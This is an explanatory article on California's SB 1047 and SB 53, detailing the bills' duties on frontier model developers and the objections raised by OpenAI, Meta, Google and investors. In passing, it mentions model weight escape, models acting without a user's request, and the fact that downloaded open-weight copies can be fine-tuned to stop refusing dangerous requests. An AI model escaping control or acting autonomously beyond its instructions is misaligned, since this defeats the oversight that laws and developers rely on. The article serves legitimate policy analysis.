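# California's SB 1047 and SB 53 as tests of what the AI industry accepts in rules on model developers

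## What are upstream AI rules, and what would SB 1047 have required?

Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) was a 2024 California bill that would have put safety duties on the companies that train the largest artificial intelligence models. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote it. Both houses of the legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. In September 2025 Newsom signed a second Wiener bill, SB 53, which covers the same kind of company but relies mostly on disclosure. AI companies, investors and trade associations took public positions on both bills, often in detailed letters. Because the bills had the same author and target but different duties, comparing these positions is an unusually direct way to see which duties the industry would accept and which it opposed.

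### Rules on models and rules on uses

An upstream rule imposes a legal duty on an AI model's developers, regardless of how anyone later uses the model. A use-based (or downstream) rule applies to a particular use of AI, or to the person who misuses it.

SB 1047 was an upstream bill. A developer would have had to check whether a very large model could help someone make a biological weapon, even if the developer meant to sell the model only as an office assistant. AB 2930, another California bill from the same session, was use-based. According to a committee analysis in *SB 1047* (2024), an archive of the bill's versions and analyses kept by the news organisation CalMatters, AB 2930 covered automated tools that make or steer "consequential" decisions about people, such as whom to hire. Anyone deploying such a tool would have had to assess its impact every year and notify the people it affected.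 AB 2930 would also have bound the tools' developers, so use-based rules can apply to those who make AI as well as those who use it. But its duties depended on what a tool was used for, and a general-purpose model that played no part in such decisions would have triggered none of them.

Much of the argument over SB 1047 was about this choice. The California Chamber of Commerce, writing for a coalition of trade associations, complained that the bill "regulates AI technology as opposed to its high-risk applications" and exposed developers to liability for failing to foresee and block other people's misuse. The case for upstream rules rests on the size of the harm. Making a biological weapon is already a crime, but prosecuting the culprit afterwards does little for the victims. If a model gave the culprit expert help, the people who built and released it may have been the last who could have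 prevented the attack. The two sides disagree mainly about whether a developer can know enough about later uses to prevent the worst of them without too great a burden.

### Frontier models and compute thresholds

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their day. A law aimed at them needs a test that a company can apply before training starts, when nobody has yet measured what the model can do. SB 1047 used a compute threshold, which is the number of arithmetic operations in training above which a rule applies, and set it at 10^26.

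The threshold of 10^26 operations was meant for the next generation of models. Wiener explained the reasoning in material that he gave the Assembly Judiciary Committee and that CalMatters reproduces. A model's average performance rises predictably with the computation used to train it, though performance on any single task is harder to predict. The computation used to train the largest models was doubling every ten months. As of mid-2024, every existing model was thought to fall below the threshold, and Wiener's material described none of them as capable of the catastrophes the bill was meant to prevent.

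Compute is an imperfect proxy for a model's abilities, because better algorithms can produce the same abilities with fewer operations. An early version of the bill, analysed in April in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), tried to account for this by also covering any model that could reasonably be expected to perform about as well on common benchmarks. Later versions dropped that clause and added a cost floor, so the training computation also had to cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The change gave up some coverage for more certainty, since a company can determine its own spending more easily than it can predict a benchmark score.

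SB 1047 would have covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. At a price of $1 per 10^18 operations, a model crosses both thresholds at the same point. If that price halved, 10^26 operations would cost only $50 million, and a developer would have to exceed 2 × 10^26 before the bill applied. As prices fell, the bill would therefore have applied only to larger and larger training runs. From 2027 a state agency could have reset the compute threshold, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million threshold, apart from a yearly inflation adjustment.

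### How organisations take a position on a bill

An organisation with a view on a California bill usually writes to the bill's author or to the committee that will hear it. Before the hearing, committee staff publish an analysis that quotes some of the letters and lists supporters and opponents. Organisations can also take the formal positions "support if amended" and "oppose unless amended", which depend on stated changes to the text. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), for example, listed the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, as opposed and the California Chamber of Commerce as opposed unless amended.

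The Senate Judiciary Committee's lists from spring 2024 name 41 supporters of SB 1047, mostly AI safety groups and small technology firms, and nine opponents, all business associations. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic appear on neither side. An association's letter does not show what each member wanted, so the letters that the large developers later signed themselves are better evidence of what those developers wanted.

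A letter on a specific text is also better evidence than a general call for regulation. By the time of the Assembly vote, LAist reported, the major AI companies had reached voluntary agreements with the White House, and with government leaders in Germany, South Korea and the United Kingdom, to test their models for dangerous capabilities. Senator Scott Wiener's office said SB 1047 "codifies commitments that the largest AI companies have already voluntarily made". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) noted in June that the required risk assessments broadly matched procedures the developers "already claim to implement". The bill still met resistance among these companies, so their agreement in principle did not predict agreement on a specific text.

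A company that says it favours regulation commits itself to very little, because it can still object to each bill. A letter about a bill has to name clauses, so anyone can check the complaint against the wording, and the bill's author can change the wording and see whether the company changes its position. But letters are also bargaining documents, so a company may ask for more than it needs, or oppose one clause because it dislikes another.

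They also go out of date. The Assembly committee warned in its September 2025 analysis that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions after recent amendments. Something similar probably happened in 2024, when an Assembly floor analysis of the 19 August text quoted the California Chamber of Commerce's objection to "potential criminal liability", although that text had just dropped the bill's perjury penalty.

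### From SB 1047's introduction to SB 53's signature

BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* reproduces the official history of the 2024 bill, and the Assembly committee's September 2025 analysis covers much of the following year.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 February 2024 | Wiener introduces SB 1047 |
| 21 May 2024 | The Senate passes it, 32–1 |
| 18 June and 2 July 2024 | The Assembly's privacy and judiciary committees approve it, 8–0 and 9–1 |
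| 15 August 2024 | The Assembly Appropriations Committee approves it, 11–3, with major amendments (in print on 19 August) |
| 28 August 2024 | The Assembly passes it, 48–16 |
| 29 August 2024 | The Senate accepts the Assembly's changes, 30–9 |
| 29 September 2024 | Newsom vetoes it |
| June 2025 | A working group that Newsom convened after the veto publishes its final report on frontier models |
| 5 September 2025 | Late amendments narrow SB 53 |
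| September 2025 | The legislature passes SB 53 and Newsom signs it |

The table uses the vote counts in the official record, which differ from those Wiener's office published. The office announced the Assembly vote as 49–15, and its release *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor* gave the final Senate vote as 29–9.

Legislators amended SB 1047 ten times between March and late August 2024, and the central duty changed more than once. The April version would have required a developer to decide before training whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability, and to certify that finding under penalty of perjury. A developer that could not do so would have had to adopt a long list of safeguards. By July, the bill applied the safeguards to every developer of a covered model and required the written safety plan to give "reasonable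 assurance" against unreasonable risk. The final text changed that standard to "reasonable care".

### What the bill required as passed

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) is the enrolled bill, the final text that both houses approved and sent to the governor. It applied to "covered models", meaning those above the compute and cost thresholds. A model made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on additional data) also counted as a covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

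Most of the duties were about preventing "critical harm", which had a high threshold. The term covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting with limited human oversight in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Other harms of comparable severity counted too, but harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not. The bill gave no number for "mass casualties" and did not define "unreasonable risk", the phrase on which its main prohibition depended. By January 2027, a state agency was to issue guidance on preventing such risks.

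**Before training** a model, the developer would have needed cybersecurity good enough to keep sophisticated attackers away from it, and the ability to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training run, the model itself and every derivative under the developer's control. This duty did not cover copies that other people had downloaded and were running on their own machines. That exemption mattered a good deal to developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters are published so that others can run and change them. The developer would also have had to consider how a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

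The third requirement was a safety and security protocol, the written plan for preventing critical harm. It had to describe:

- the protections the developer would use, and how it would test for unreasonable risk;
- how the tests dealt with later changes to the model, including changes made by others;
- the conditions under which the developer would order a full shutdown;
- how the developer could amend the plan.

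The plan had to be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer was following it. A senior employee had to be responsible for compliance. The developer had to review the plan each year, publish it with redactions for trade secrets and public safety, and show the full version to the state's Attorney General on request.

**Reasonable care** is the standard used in negligence law, meaning the care that a reasonable person would take in the same situation. California's Civil Code already makes people responsible for injuries they cause through lack of ordinary care, and the Assembly Judiciary Committee's staff thought that existing law should in theory allow a claim against a negligent AI developer. But a negligence suit follows an injury, while SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care before training a model and again before releasing it.

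In deciding whether a developer had met the standard, courts would have considered the quality of its protocol, whether it had followed the protocol, how rigorously it had investigated the risks, and how its protocol compared with those of other developers of similarly powerful models. None of these factors was conclusive. The comparison would still have put pressure on companies with visibly weaker safeguards than their rivals, because the Attorney General could have cited the difference against them.

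**Before release**, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. It would also have had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place and to ensure that the model's actions could be traced back to the model. The bill would have barred a developer from releasing a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The same ban would have covered the developer's own use of the model, except for training, evaluation or legal compliance. The developer would have judged the risk itself, without needing official approval before release, but the Attorney General could have challenged that judgement in court.

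**Audits and reports.** From 1 January 2026, each developer would have had to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the audit report. The chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance, including an assessment of the risk that the developer's own protocol might not be enough. The developer would also have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the Attorney General. Incidents included theft or escape of the model's parameters, a critical failure of the developer's controls, and a model acting on its own rather than at a user's request, if the event demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm.

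**Cloud providers.** SB 1047 would have placed some duties on companies that operate large computing clusters, defined as machines with fast internal networks and a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. At full theoretical speed, a cluster with that minimum capacity would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations. When a customer used enough capacity to train a covered model, the operator would have had to record who the customer was, how it paid and what it wanted the computing for. The operator would also have had to assess whether the customer meant to train a covered model, keep the records for seven years, and be able to shut down the customer's resources.

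SB 1047 would have prohibited developers from stopping employees who wanted to report violations to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, or punishing them for doing so. This whistleblower protection would also have covered reports that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if nobody had broken any law, and even if the model was too small for the rest of the bill to apply. Contractors and unpaid advisers working on these risks would have counted as employees. Developers would also have had to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who used it monthly updates.

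SB 1047 would have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models within the Government Operations Agency, an existing state body. The governor would have appointed five members, subject to Senate confirmation, and legislative leaders the other four. The seats would have included one for the AI industry and one for the open-source community, but no member could have had a financial interest in a company the board regulated. The agency would have updated the compute thresholds each year and written binding rules for auditors and guidance on preventing critical harm, all subject to the board's approval. The board would have had no power to license models or block a release.

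**Penalties.** Under the bill, only the Attorney General could sue for penalties or damages, including punitive damages. An employee harmed by a breach of the whistleblower rules could ask a court for a temporary or preliminary injunction. The maximum civil penalty was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation and 30% for later ones, or about $10 million and $30 million for a model just above the $100 million floor. These penalties applied only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or amounted to an imminent risk or threat to public safety. Retaliation against a whistleblower carried a separate Labor Code penalty without that condition. Cloud operators faced up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones, capped at $10 million for related violations. Any contract clause shifting a developer's liability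 onto its customers was void.

A court could also issue an injunction, ordering a developer to do something or to stop doing it. The bill did not require harm to have occurred first, so some legal action over inadequate safeguards remained possible before anything went wrong. But *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Calvin's summary for one of the groups that sponsored the bill, points out that California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. If there was no imminent danger, a developer would have faced no civil penalty for a weak safety protocol, and probably no injunction either.

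### What the August 2024 amendments removed

Letters from July 2024 address an earlier version of the bill than letters from late August. On 15 August, Wiener accepted amendments, some of which Anthropic had asked for, that rewrote the enforcement provisions and removed the proposed regulator. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported the next day that some people thought the changes weakened the bill while making it more likely to pass the Assembly. The table compares the 3 July version with the text as passed.

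| Subject | Text of 3 July 2024 | Text as passed |
|---|---|---|
| Legal standard | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |
| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division, able to charge developers fees, under a board of five | No Division; an existing agency takes over its main tasks, under a board of nine |
| Annual compliance document | A certificate under penalty of perjury | A signed statement with no perjury clause |
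| Civil penalties on developers for safety violations | Any violation from 2026 | Only violations that cause harm or an imminent risk or threat |
| Court orders | Shutdown or deletion of a model named as possible remedies | Injunctions in general terms |
| Who can sue for penalties and damages | The Attorney General and, on whistleblower matters, the Labor Commissioner | The Attorney General |
| Prices | Developers and cloud operators publish uniform price schedules | No such duty |
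| Tests | Specific tests fixed before training | A testing procedure before training; a record of the specific tests before release |
| Fine-tuning that creates a new covered model | 3 × 10^25 operations | The same, and a cost above $10 million |

Two of these changes addressed complaints about legal exposure. One replaced "reasonable assurance", which can be read as a promise about the result, with "reasonable care", which concerns the developer's conduct. Calvin explained this change by noting that models can behave unexpectedly and that nobody can foresee every harm. The other limited civil penalties, in response to what he called concerns about "premature enforcement".

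Some of the August changes made the bill stricter. The August text moved the start of audits from 2028, the date in the July text, to 2026, a change that Calvin's summary does not list. Developers would have had to publish redacted versions of their protocols and audit reports; previously, the protocol would have gone only to the new Division. The amendments extended the prohibition on unreasonable risk, which had covered commercial or public use, to most internal use as well, although they also changed the wording from a risk that a model "can" cause critical harm to a risk that it "will". They also made auditors liable for knowingly misrepresenting their findings. A smaller round of amendments on 22 August added the independence rules for board members.

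A July letter attacking the perjury clause or the Frontier Model Division is therefore good evidence of opposition to those provisions, but not to the bill that reached Newsom. A company that still opposed the bill at the end of August, after both were removed, must have objected to something else.

### A worked example: a $150 million model and a $5 million fine-tune

Suppose a laboratory spends $150 million on computing to train a model, and a start-up then spends $5 million fine-tuning a copy for legal work. At $1 per 10^18 operations, the price at which the bill's cost and computing thresholds coincide, the laboratory has used 1.5 × 10^26 operations and the start-up 5 × 10^24.

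The laboratory exceeds both thresholds, so all the requirements described above apply to it. Before training, it must have its security measures, shutdown capability and protocol in place. If it rents computing power, the cloud operator must record the laboratory's identity and purpose. Before release, it must test the model and keep the records. Afterwards, it must pay for annual audits and report incidents within 72 hours. If it breaks these rules and someone is hurt as a result, the maximum penalty is $15 million for a first violation and $45 million for a later one.

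The start-up has no duties under the bill. A company that fine-tunes a covered model becomes a "developer" only if the fine-tuning uses more than 3 × 10^25 operations and costs more than $10 million. The start-up has used a sixth of that computation and spent half that amount. It doesn't need a protocol or an auditor, and its cloud provider doesn't have to question it. A client injured by the product can still sue for negligence under ordinary law.

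It is harder to say who is responsible for the fine-tuned copy. The laboratory's duties extended to "covered model derivatives", which would naturally seem to include a lightly modified copy. But the August amendments added the $10 million figure to the definition of a derivative as well as that of a covered model. Read literally, that clause counts a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. The start-up's $5 million version would then be neither a covered model nor a derivative, while a $12 million version would be a derivative and so the laboratory's responsibility. A drafting error seems the most likely explanation, since it is hard to see why anyone would want to hold the laboratory responsible for the larger change but not the smaller one. Calvin presented the threshold as protection for small fine-tuners and did not mention releasing the original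 developer.

Despite the slip, the laboratory would still have had some duties. Its protocol would have had to cover the risks of later modification, which the bill defined to include fine-tuning, however little or much it cost. Critical harm also included harm that the original model had "materially enabled", so if the start-up's version helped someone attack a power grid, the laboratory could still have had to show that it took reasonable care. If the start-up had fine-tuned the model on the laboratory's servers, the laboratory would have controlled the copy and, if the copy counted as a derivative, would have needed to be able to shut it down. It would have had no such duty if the start-up had downloaded the parameters and was running them itself.

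At the same price per operation, the start-up would have had to spend about $30 million on fine-tuning before it counted as a developer and needed its own protocol and auditor.

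## Why did OpenAI, Google and Meta object to SB 1047?

OpenAI, Google and Meta each sent California officials a letter criticising SB 1047, but their reasons differed. OpenAI thought the federal government, rather than a state, should regulate frontier models. Meta argued that the bill required tests nobody had yet developed and would hold developers responsible for what other people did with open-weight models. Google's reasons are less clear because press reports give only its general conclusions.

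Google and Meta had mostly let trade groups such as TechNet speak for them until that summer, as Korte and Gardiner reported in *Big Tech and the little guy* (2024), an edition of POLITICO's California newsletter. The two companies began writing in their own names in June, when the bill was moving through the Assembly with little resistance. The Assembly Judiciary Committee's analysis, summarised in Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*, includes their formal positions and lists IBM as fully opposed.

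| Company | Signatory | Date | Formal position | Version of the bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Alice Friend, head of AI and emerging technology policy | June 2024 | Oppose unless amended | June text, with the "reasonable assurance" standard and a Frontier Model Division |
| Meta | Rob Sherman, vice president and deputy chief privacy officer for policy | 25 June 2024 | "Concerns" | June text |
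| OpenAI | Jason Kwon, chief strategy officer | 21 August 2024 | Oppose | August text, with "reasonable care" and no Division |

### OpenAI's case for federal regulation

OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener a week before the Assembly vote, copying Newsom and the members of the Assembly. In the letter, Kwon endorsed the bill's main aim of ensuring that companies develop and deploy frontier systems safely, but he disagreed about who should regulate them.

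Kwon argued that chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks are matters of national security. He said federal bodies such as the National Security Council, the intelligence agencies and the US AI Safety Institute have the expertise to manage these risks and can deal with their international side. Because few people have this expertise, he argued, state hiring would leave fewer of them for federal agencies. He also warned that separate state laws would form a "patchwork", whereas one set of federal rules would help the United States keep its lead over countries like China. He wrote that even the balance between open and closed models involves export controls and investment rules, which federal authorities are best placed to manage.

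Under his proposal, the states could still pass laws on bias in hiring and on deepfakes, and help to build data centres and power plants. Such laws are use-based rules, so OpenAI was proposing that Washington regulate frontier models and the states regulate particular uses. On paper, at least, OpenAI accepted upstream rules and objected only to a state making them. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) went further when it asked Newsom for a veto, writing that "there was no fixing this bill" however often legislators amended it.

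The national security argument fits some parts of SB 1047 better than others. Judging whether a model's answers would really help someone make a nerve agent takes specialist and sometimes secret knowledge, which a state attorney general's office is unlikely to have. But the bill left testing and the first judgement of risk to the developer. The state would have needed expertise mainly to write guidance and argue in court that a developer had been careless. The bill also covered cyberattacks and serious crimes committed by a model acting largely on its own, and states routinely deal with crime and property damage.

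Another difficulty is that Congress had passed no law imposing comparable duties on developers. Kwon listed the companies' voluntary commitments to the White House, President Biden's executive order on AI, and three bills in Congress that OpenAI supported. He said the bills would give the AI Safety Institute the backing of Congress, widen access to research resources and strengthen AI education. None of the provisions he described would require a developer to test a model or write a safety plan.

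Wiener told Lovely (2024), in *California’s AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, that he would prefer "one strong federal law" but wasn't expecting one, since Congress had hardly regulated technology in decades. He also pointed out that the Republican Party's platform promised to repeal Biden's order, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*.

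Microsoft also wanted federal legislation, but it told KQED that it had taken no position on the bill. Robyn Hines, its senior director of state government affairs, said in KQED's *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote* that the company would keep working with Wiener. Since a company could prefer federal rules and stay neutral on a state bill, OpenAI needed the stronger claim that a state law would do harm while Congress was still deciding to justify its opposition.

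### Did OpenAI criticise any provision of the bill?

Wiener replied that OpenAI's letter did not criticise a single provision of SB 1047. This is slightly unfair if taken literally, because in the letter Kwon named the safety and security protocols, the Attorney General's enforcement role and the Board of Frontier Models, and objected to state bodies holding such powers over national security risks.

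However, Wiener was right about the duties themselves. The letter does not argue that a safety protocol would be hard to write or that annual audits would cost too much. Nor does it object to the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, the shutdown requirement or the meaning of "reasonable care". It therefore gave legislators very little they could redraft to win OpenAI over. Abolishing the Board would have left the Attorney General in charge of enforcement. Removing weapons from the definition of critical harm would have addressed the national security objection but not the complaint about a patchwork. A safe harbour, treating compliance with federal rules as compliance with California's, might have eased the patchwork problem, but Kwon did not ask for one.

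The timing also suggests that the details of the bill mattered little to OpenAI's stated position. Lovely cites a New York Times report from 14 August that OpenAI had already told Wiener serious AI risks were national security issues for the federal government. The next day, Wiener accepted the August amendments, which substantially changed the bill. A week later, OpenAI gave the same reason for opposing the amended version.

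Kwon's other main argument was economic. In his letter, he quoted Representative Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, on the "real risk" that companies would incorporate elsewhere or withhold their models from California. He added that the bill would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave, but he did not say that OpenAI itself would go. Fortune (2024) summarised the argument a little less carefully, as a claim that companies would leave California if the bill passed.

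Wiener had answered this prediction at the Assembly Judiciary Committee's hearing on 2 July, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024). He said the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, so a company that moved to Miami would still have to comply unless it stopped doing business in the state. He added that opponents of California's data privacy law had also predicted an exodus, which never came.

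This answers the threat of relocation well, but it is weaker against the threat of withholding models, which a company could carry out without moving anyone. Lofgren's letter, published by the House Science Committee Democrats, gave the real example of Meta deciding not to release some advanced models in Europe. Still, a developer covered by SB 1047 would have just spent more than $100 million on computing for a single model. Withholding that model to avoid writing a safety protocol would be expensive, because the developer would give up customers in a state with one of the world's largest economies.

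### Meta's objection that the required tests did not exist

Meta objected to the contents of the bill. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* gives the fullest account of Sherman's five-page letter, which criticized the bill for "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist". Sherman wrote that there were no benchmarks for the kind of safety testing the bill proposed. Industry and governments were still working out which benchmarks and testing frameworks to use.

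Members of Congress also called the necessary standards, benchmarks and evaluations "significantly underdeveloped" in a letter of 19 August published by the House Science Committee Democrats. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-founder of the AI company Databricks, told the July hearing that the bill would regulate hypothetical risks with hypothetical tests. He wanted the state to fund research into better benchmarks and publish them. Public and commercial pressure would then push companies to use them, and legislators could consider a mandate once people understood the risks and the tests.

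Sherman's claim that no benchmarks existed was too strong. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and testified for the bill, had built an evaluation with the company Scale AI that serves as a proxy for a model's usefulness in making weapons of mass destruction. But a proxy gives only indirect evidence of the danger, and a good score on one test does not establish that a model is safe.

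The strength of this objection depended on the bill's wording, and Meta had a serious point against the June text. SB 1047 never prescribed a benchmark, so developers could choose their own tests, but the June text required the safety protocol to identify specific tests "sufficient to provide reasonable assurance" that neither the model nor its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk. A developer that considered every available test inadequate could not honestly have written such a protocol.

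Redrafting could address this point, and Wiener told the July hearing that he was "all ears" if anyone had better language on testing. The August text no longer required developers to name specific tests in advance, and it required only reasonable care. A company that used the best tests available, knowing they were imperfect, would have had a fair chance of meeting that standard.

Meta said little about what wording it would have accepted. In early August its state policy manager, Kevin McKinley, told the Los Angeles Times editorial board that Meta shared the goals Wiener described, but that SB 1047 was "a really hard bill to red line and fix". The company declined to discuss the amendments when they came out a week later.

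### Turning voluntary commitments into law

Wiener usually answered complaints about testing by pointing to the laboratories' voluntary commitments, and he told the July hearing that Meta had made them too. It would be odd for so many companies to have agreed to testing if it was impossible.

That deals with the claim that nobody can test for catastrophic risks, but it does not fully answer Meta's letter. A company can keep a promise to test its model by running whatever tests it has. The June text also required it to vouch that the tests were sufficient, with penalties if it failed in its duties. SB 1047 added outside audits, a shutdown capability and a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. Wiener's description of the bill as putting existing commitments into law fits its testing requirement fairly well, but the rest of it less well.

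His stronger argument was that the promises might not last. According to The Markup, he warned that nobody knew who would be running these companies in five years, or what pressure they would be under to make a profit. At the July hearing, Assemblymember Damon Connolly asked the bill's opponents why the public should rely on voluntary commitments when the possible harms were catastrophic. Stoica answered that companies would want to do well on any credible public benchmark. Hendrycks was less trusting, and noted that Meta had disbanded its responsible AI team.

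Reputation probably encourages companies to run tests whose results they expect to publish. It gives them much less reason to delay a profitable model after a worrying result that only they have seen. SB 1047's record-keeping rules and its ban on unreasonably risky releases would have mattered mainly in the second case.

### Responsibility for open-weight models

Meta had an unusually large stake in open-weight models. According to The Markup, people had downloaded its Llama models more than 300 million times. Sherman argued that SB 1047 would make developers liable for situations they were not equipped to prevent, and so discourage them from sharing their models. He said this would hurt start-ups that build on such models, as investors also argued.

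The worry has a technical basis. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, close accounts and fix faults. Once it publishes the model's parameters, it can do none of this for downloaded copies, and anyone who has a copy can fine-tune it to stop refusing dangerous requests.

The June text made the original developer responsible for reasonable safeguards on both the model and its "covered model derivatives". These included copies with the safeguards removed and copies fine-tuned with up to 3 × 10^25 operations, which was 30% of the bill's main compute threshold.

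Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection thought the bill's requirements were "not onerous" but doubted that a developer could keep a model safe through so much modification. They used GPT-4, then one of OpenAI's most advanced models, as an example. Leaked figures suggested that OpenAI had trained it on 13 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that a language model processes. OpenAI reported that its models' behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is one 65-millionth of GPT-4's training data.

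The leaked figures may be inaccurate, and a change in behaviour is not necessarily dangerous. But the gap is so wide that even a large error would not change the conclusion. Someone could alter a model for very little money, and under SB 1047 its original developer would still have been responsible for the result.

Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024), three organisations closely involved in open-source software and AI, shared Meta's concern. They told Wiener on 8 August that they supported the goal of responsible AI development but thought the bill needed significant improvement to avoid harming the open-source community.

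In his statement on Meta's letter, Wiener said that the bill "doesn't ban open sourcing". At the July hearing, he said that anyone harmed through an open-weight model could already sue its developer under ordinary law. He argued that SB 1047 would expose developers to less risk than that, because only the Attorney General could enforce it, and only against a developer that had neglected its duties and whose model had then caused a catastrophe. This last condition made the bill sound milder than it was, since the August amendments had not yet limited civil penalties.

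He also pointed to two changes he had already made for open-source developers. The first clarified that a developer did not have to be able to shut down copies outside its control, which settled that complaint. The second was the fine-tuning limit, above which the original developer was no longer responsible. This limit helped only with very expensive modifications, but the committee's staff were worried about cheap ones.

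The change to "reasonable care" in August probably helped open-weight developers more than either of these. A developer could fine-tune its own model in the ways an attacker might. If the model gave no serious help with a catastrophic crime even without safeguards, the developer could publish the parameters and have a good defence if something unexpected happened later. But Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI told the Los Angeles Times that the amendments did little for open-source communities and were "more about optics than substance".

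A harder case is a model that would be dangerous without its safeguards. Its developer could perhaps offer it safely from its own servers, but could hardly publish the parameters without creating an unreasonable risk, so SB 1047 would in practice have prohibited its open release. Only an exemption for open-weight models could have solved this problem, and the bill would then not have covered the models that are hardest to control after release. This part of Meta's objection therefore applies to upstream safety rules in general, because any duty to prevent catastrophic misuse will weigh most heavily on developers who give up control of their models.

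Laura Bennett, representing the California Chamber of Commerce, made a broader version of the argument at the July hearing. She compared the bill to making an engine designer certify that nobody would ever build a dangerous car around the engine. Wiener accepted the comparison but replied that the law punishes reckless drivers and also requires manufacturers to design vehicles in ways that reduce the risk. He denied that SB 1047 demanded any guarantee, and Lovely quotes a clause that supports him, which says that reasonable assurance did not mean "full certainty or practical certainty".

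Opponents also warned that restricting American open-weight models would benefit China. Stoica predicted that if SB 1047 passed, people would be using open models from overseas, probably from China, within a year. He noted that three of the six best open models were already Chinese. Newsom vetoed the bill, and by late 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese anyway, although the bill could still have hurt American developers.

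### What Google asked for

Friend sent Google's letter to Assembly members and the Newsom administration. Korte and Gardiner report that she argued the bill would unintentionally undercut innovation without doing much about known risks and harms. The Markup quotes a sharper claim, that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment".

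"Oppose unless amended" implies that some changes would have satisfied Google. Neither these two reports nor Transformer's lists the changes it wanted, so they don't show whether the August amendments met any of its conditions. Friend's reference to "known" harms may mean that Google preferred rules about problems that already exist. If so, Google was closer to rejecting the idea behind SB 1047 than to disputing its wording, but one reported phrase is weak evidence for this. The complaint about California's competitiveness is even less informative, since a company could make it about almost any state law that raised its costs.

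These companies criticized the bill's protections for whistleblowers very little. The Markup found that the long letters from Google, Meta and Microsoft hardly mentioned them, and Google declined to comment on them. An Assembly committee had recommended expanding the protections only in June, so letters from that month may have been written too early to address the change. OpenAI's letter came two months later and does not mention the protections.

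## Why did Andreessen Horowitz and other investors oppose SB 1047?

Investors' main objection to SB 1047 was that it regulated the people who build AI models instead of punishing those who misuse them. This objection went further than OpenAI's, because it would apply equally to a federal version of the bill. Some of the investors' specific claims about prison, start-ups and a "kill switch" were wrong, but others pointed to real drafting problems.

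The most prominent investors in the campaign against SB 1047 were Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm usually called a16z, and Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups. Both presented themselves as speaking for "the little guy", although Transformer pointed out that both owned stakes in OpenAI. a16z launched a website, stopsb1047.com, with a form letter for Californians to send to their representatives.

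### The Andreessen Horowitz letter

Andreessen Horowitz (2024) set out its case in a letter to Wiener on 2 August, replying to Wiener's *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), which he had sent on 1 July. Jaikumar Ramaswamy, the firm's chief legal officer, signed it. He was writing about the July text, which still contained the perjury clause and the Frontier Model Division, and he made seven objections:

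- The bill would cover start-ups, because its thresholds were arbitrary and would take in more models over time.
- The threat of a perjury charge would discourage people from developing AI in California.
- Developers would face new civil liability, including penalties of up to 30% of a model's computing cost.
- Technology companies would leave the state.
- Important terms, including "artificial intelligence" itself, were too vague.
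- The shutdown requirement would create a "kill switch" that hackers could exploit.
- The bill would favour closed models over open ones.

Ramaswamy's broadest argument was that regulation typically begins "when technology is deployed to consumers", and that the freedom to research and publish before then had helped American companies succeed. SB 1047 would have imposed requirements on developers before they trained a model, even if they never sold it.

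This is a fair description of most software law. But legislators can usually wait for a product's release because an unreleased product can't hurt many people. A frontier model might hurt many people before release, since thieves could steal its parameters or the developer could use it dangerously in-house. SB 1047 therefore imposed security and shutdown duties before training started, but did not require developers to assess the finished model until they were about to use or release it.

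The letter also raised constitutional objections. US courts can strike down a state law if its burden on trade between states clearly outweighs its local benefits, under a doctrine known as the dormant Commerce Clause. Ramaswamy called SB 1047's burdens "tremendous" and its benefits to California "essentially nil". He cited a 2023 Supreme Court case to show that most justices still accept this test. But the challengers lost that case, and California kept its housing rules for pigs whose meat is sold in the state, even though most of the affected farms were elsewhere. A challenge to SB 1047 would probably have been difficult too, unless a court agreed that the bill had almost no benefits.

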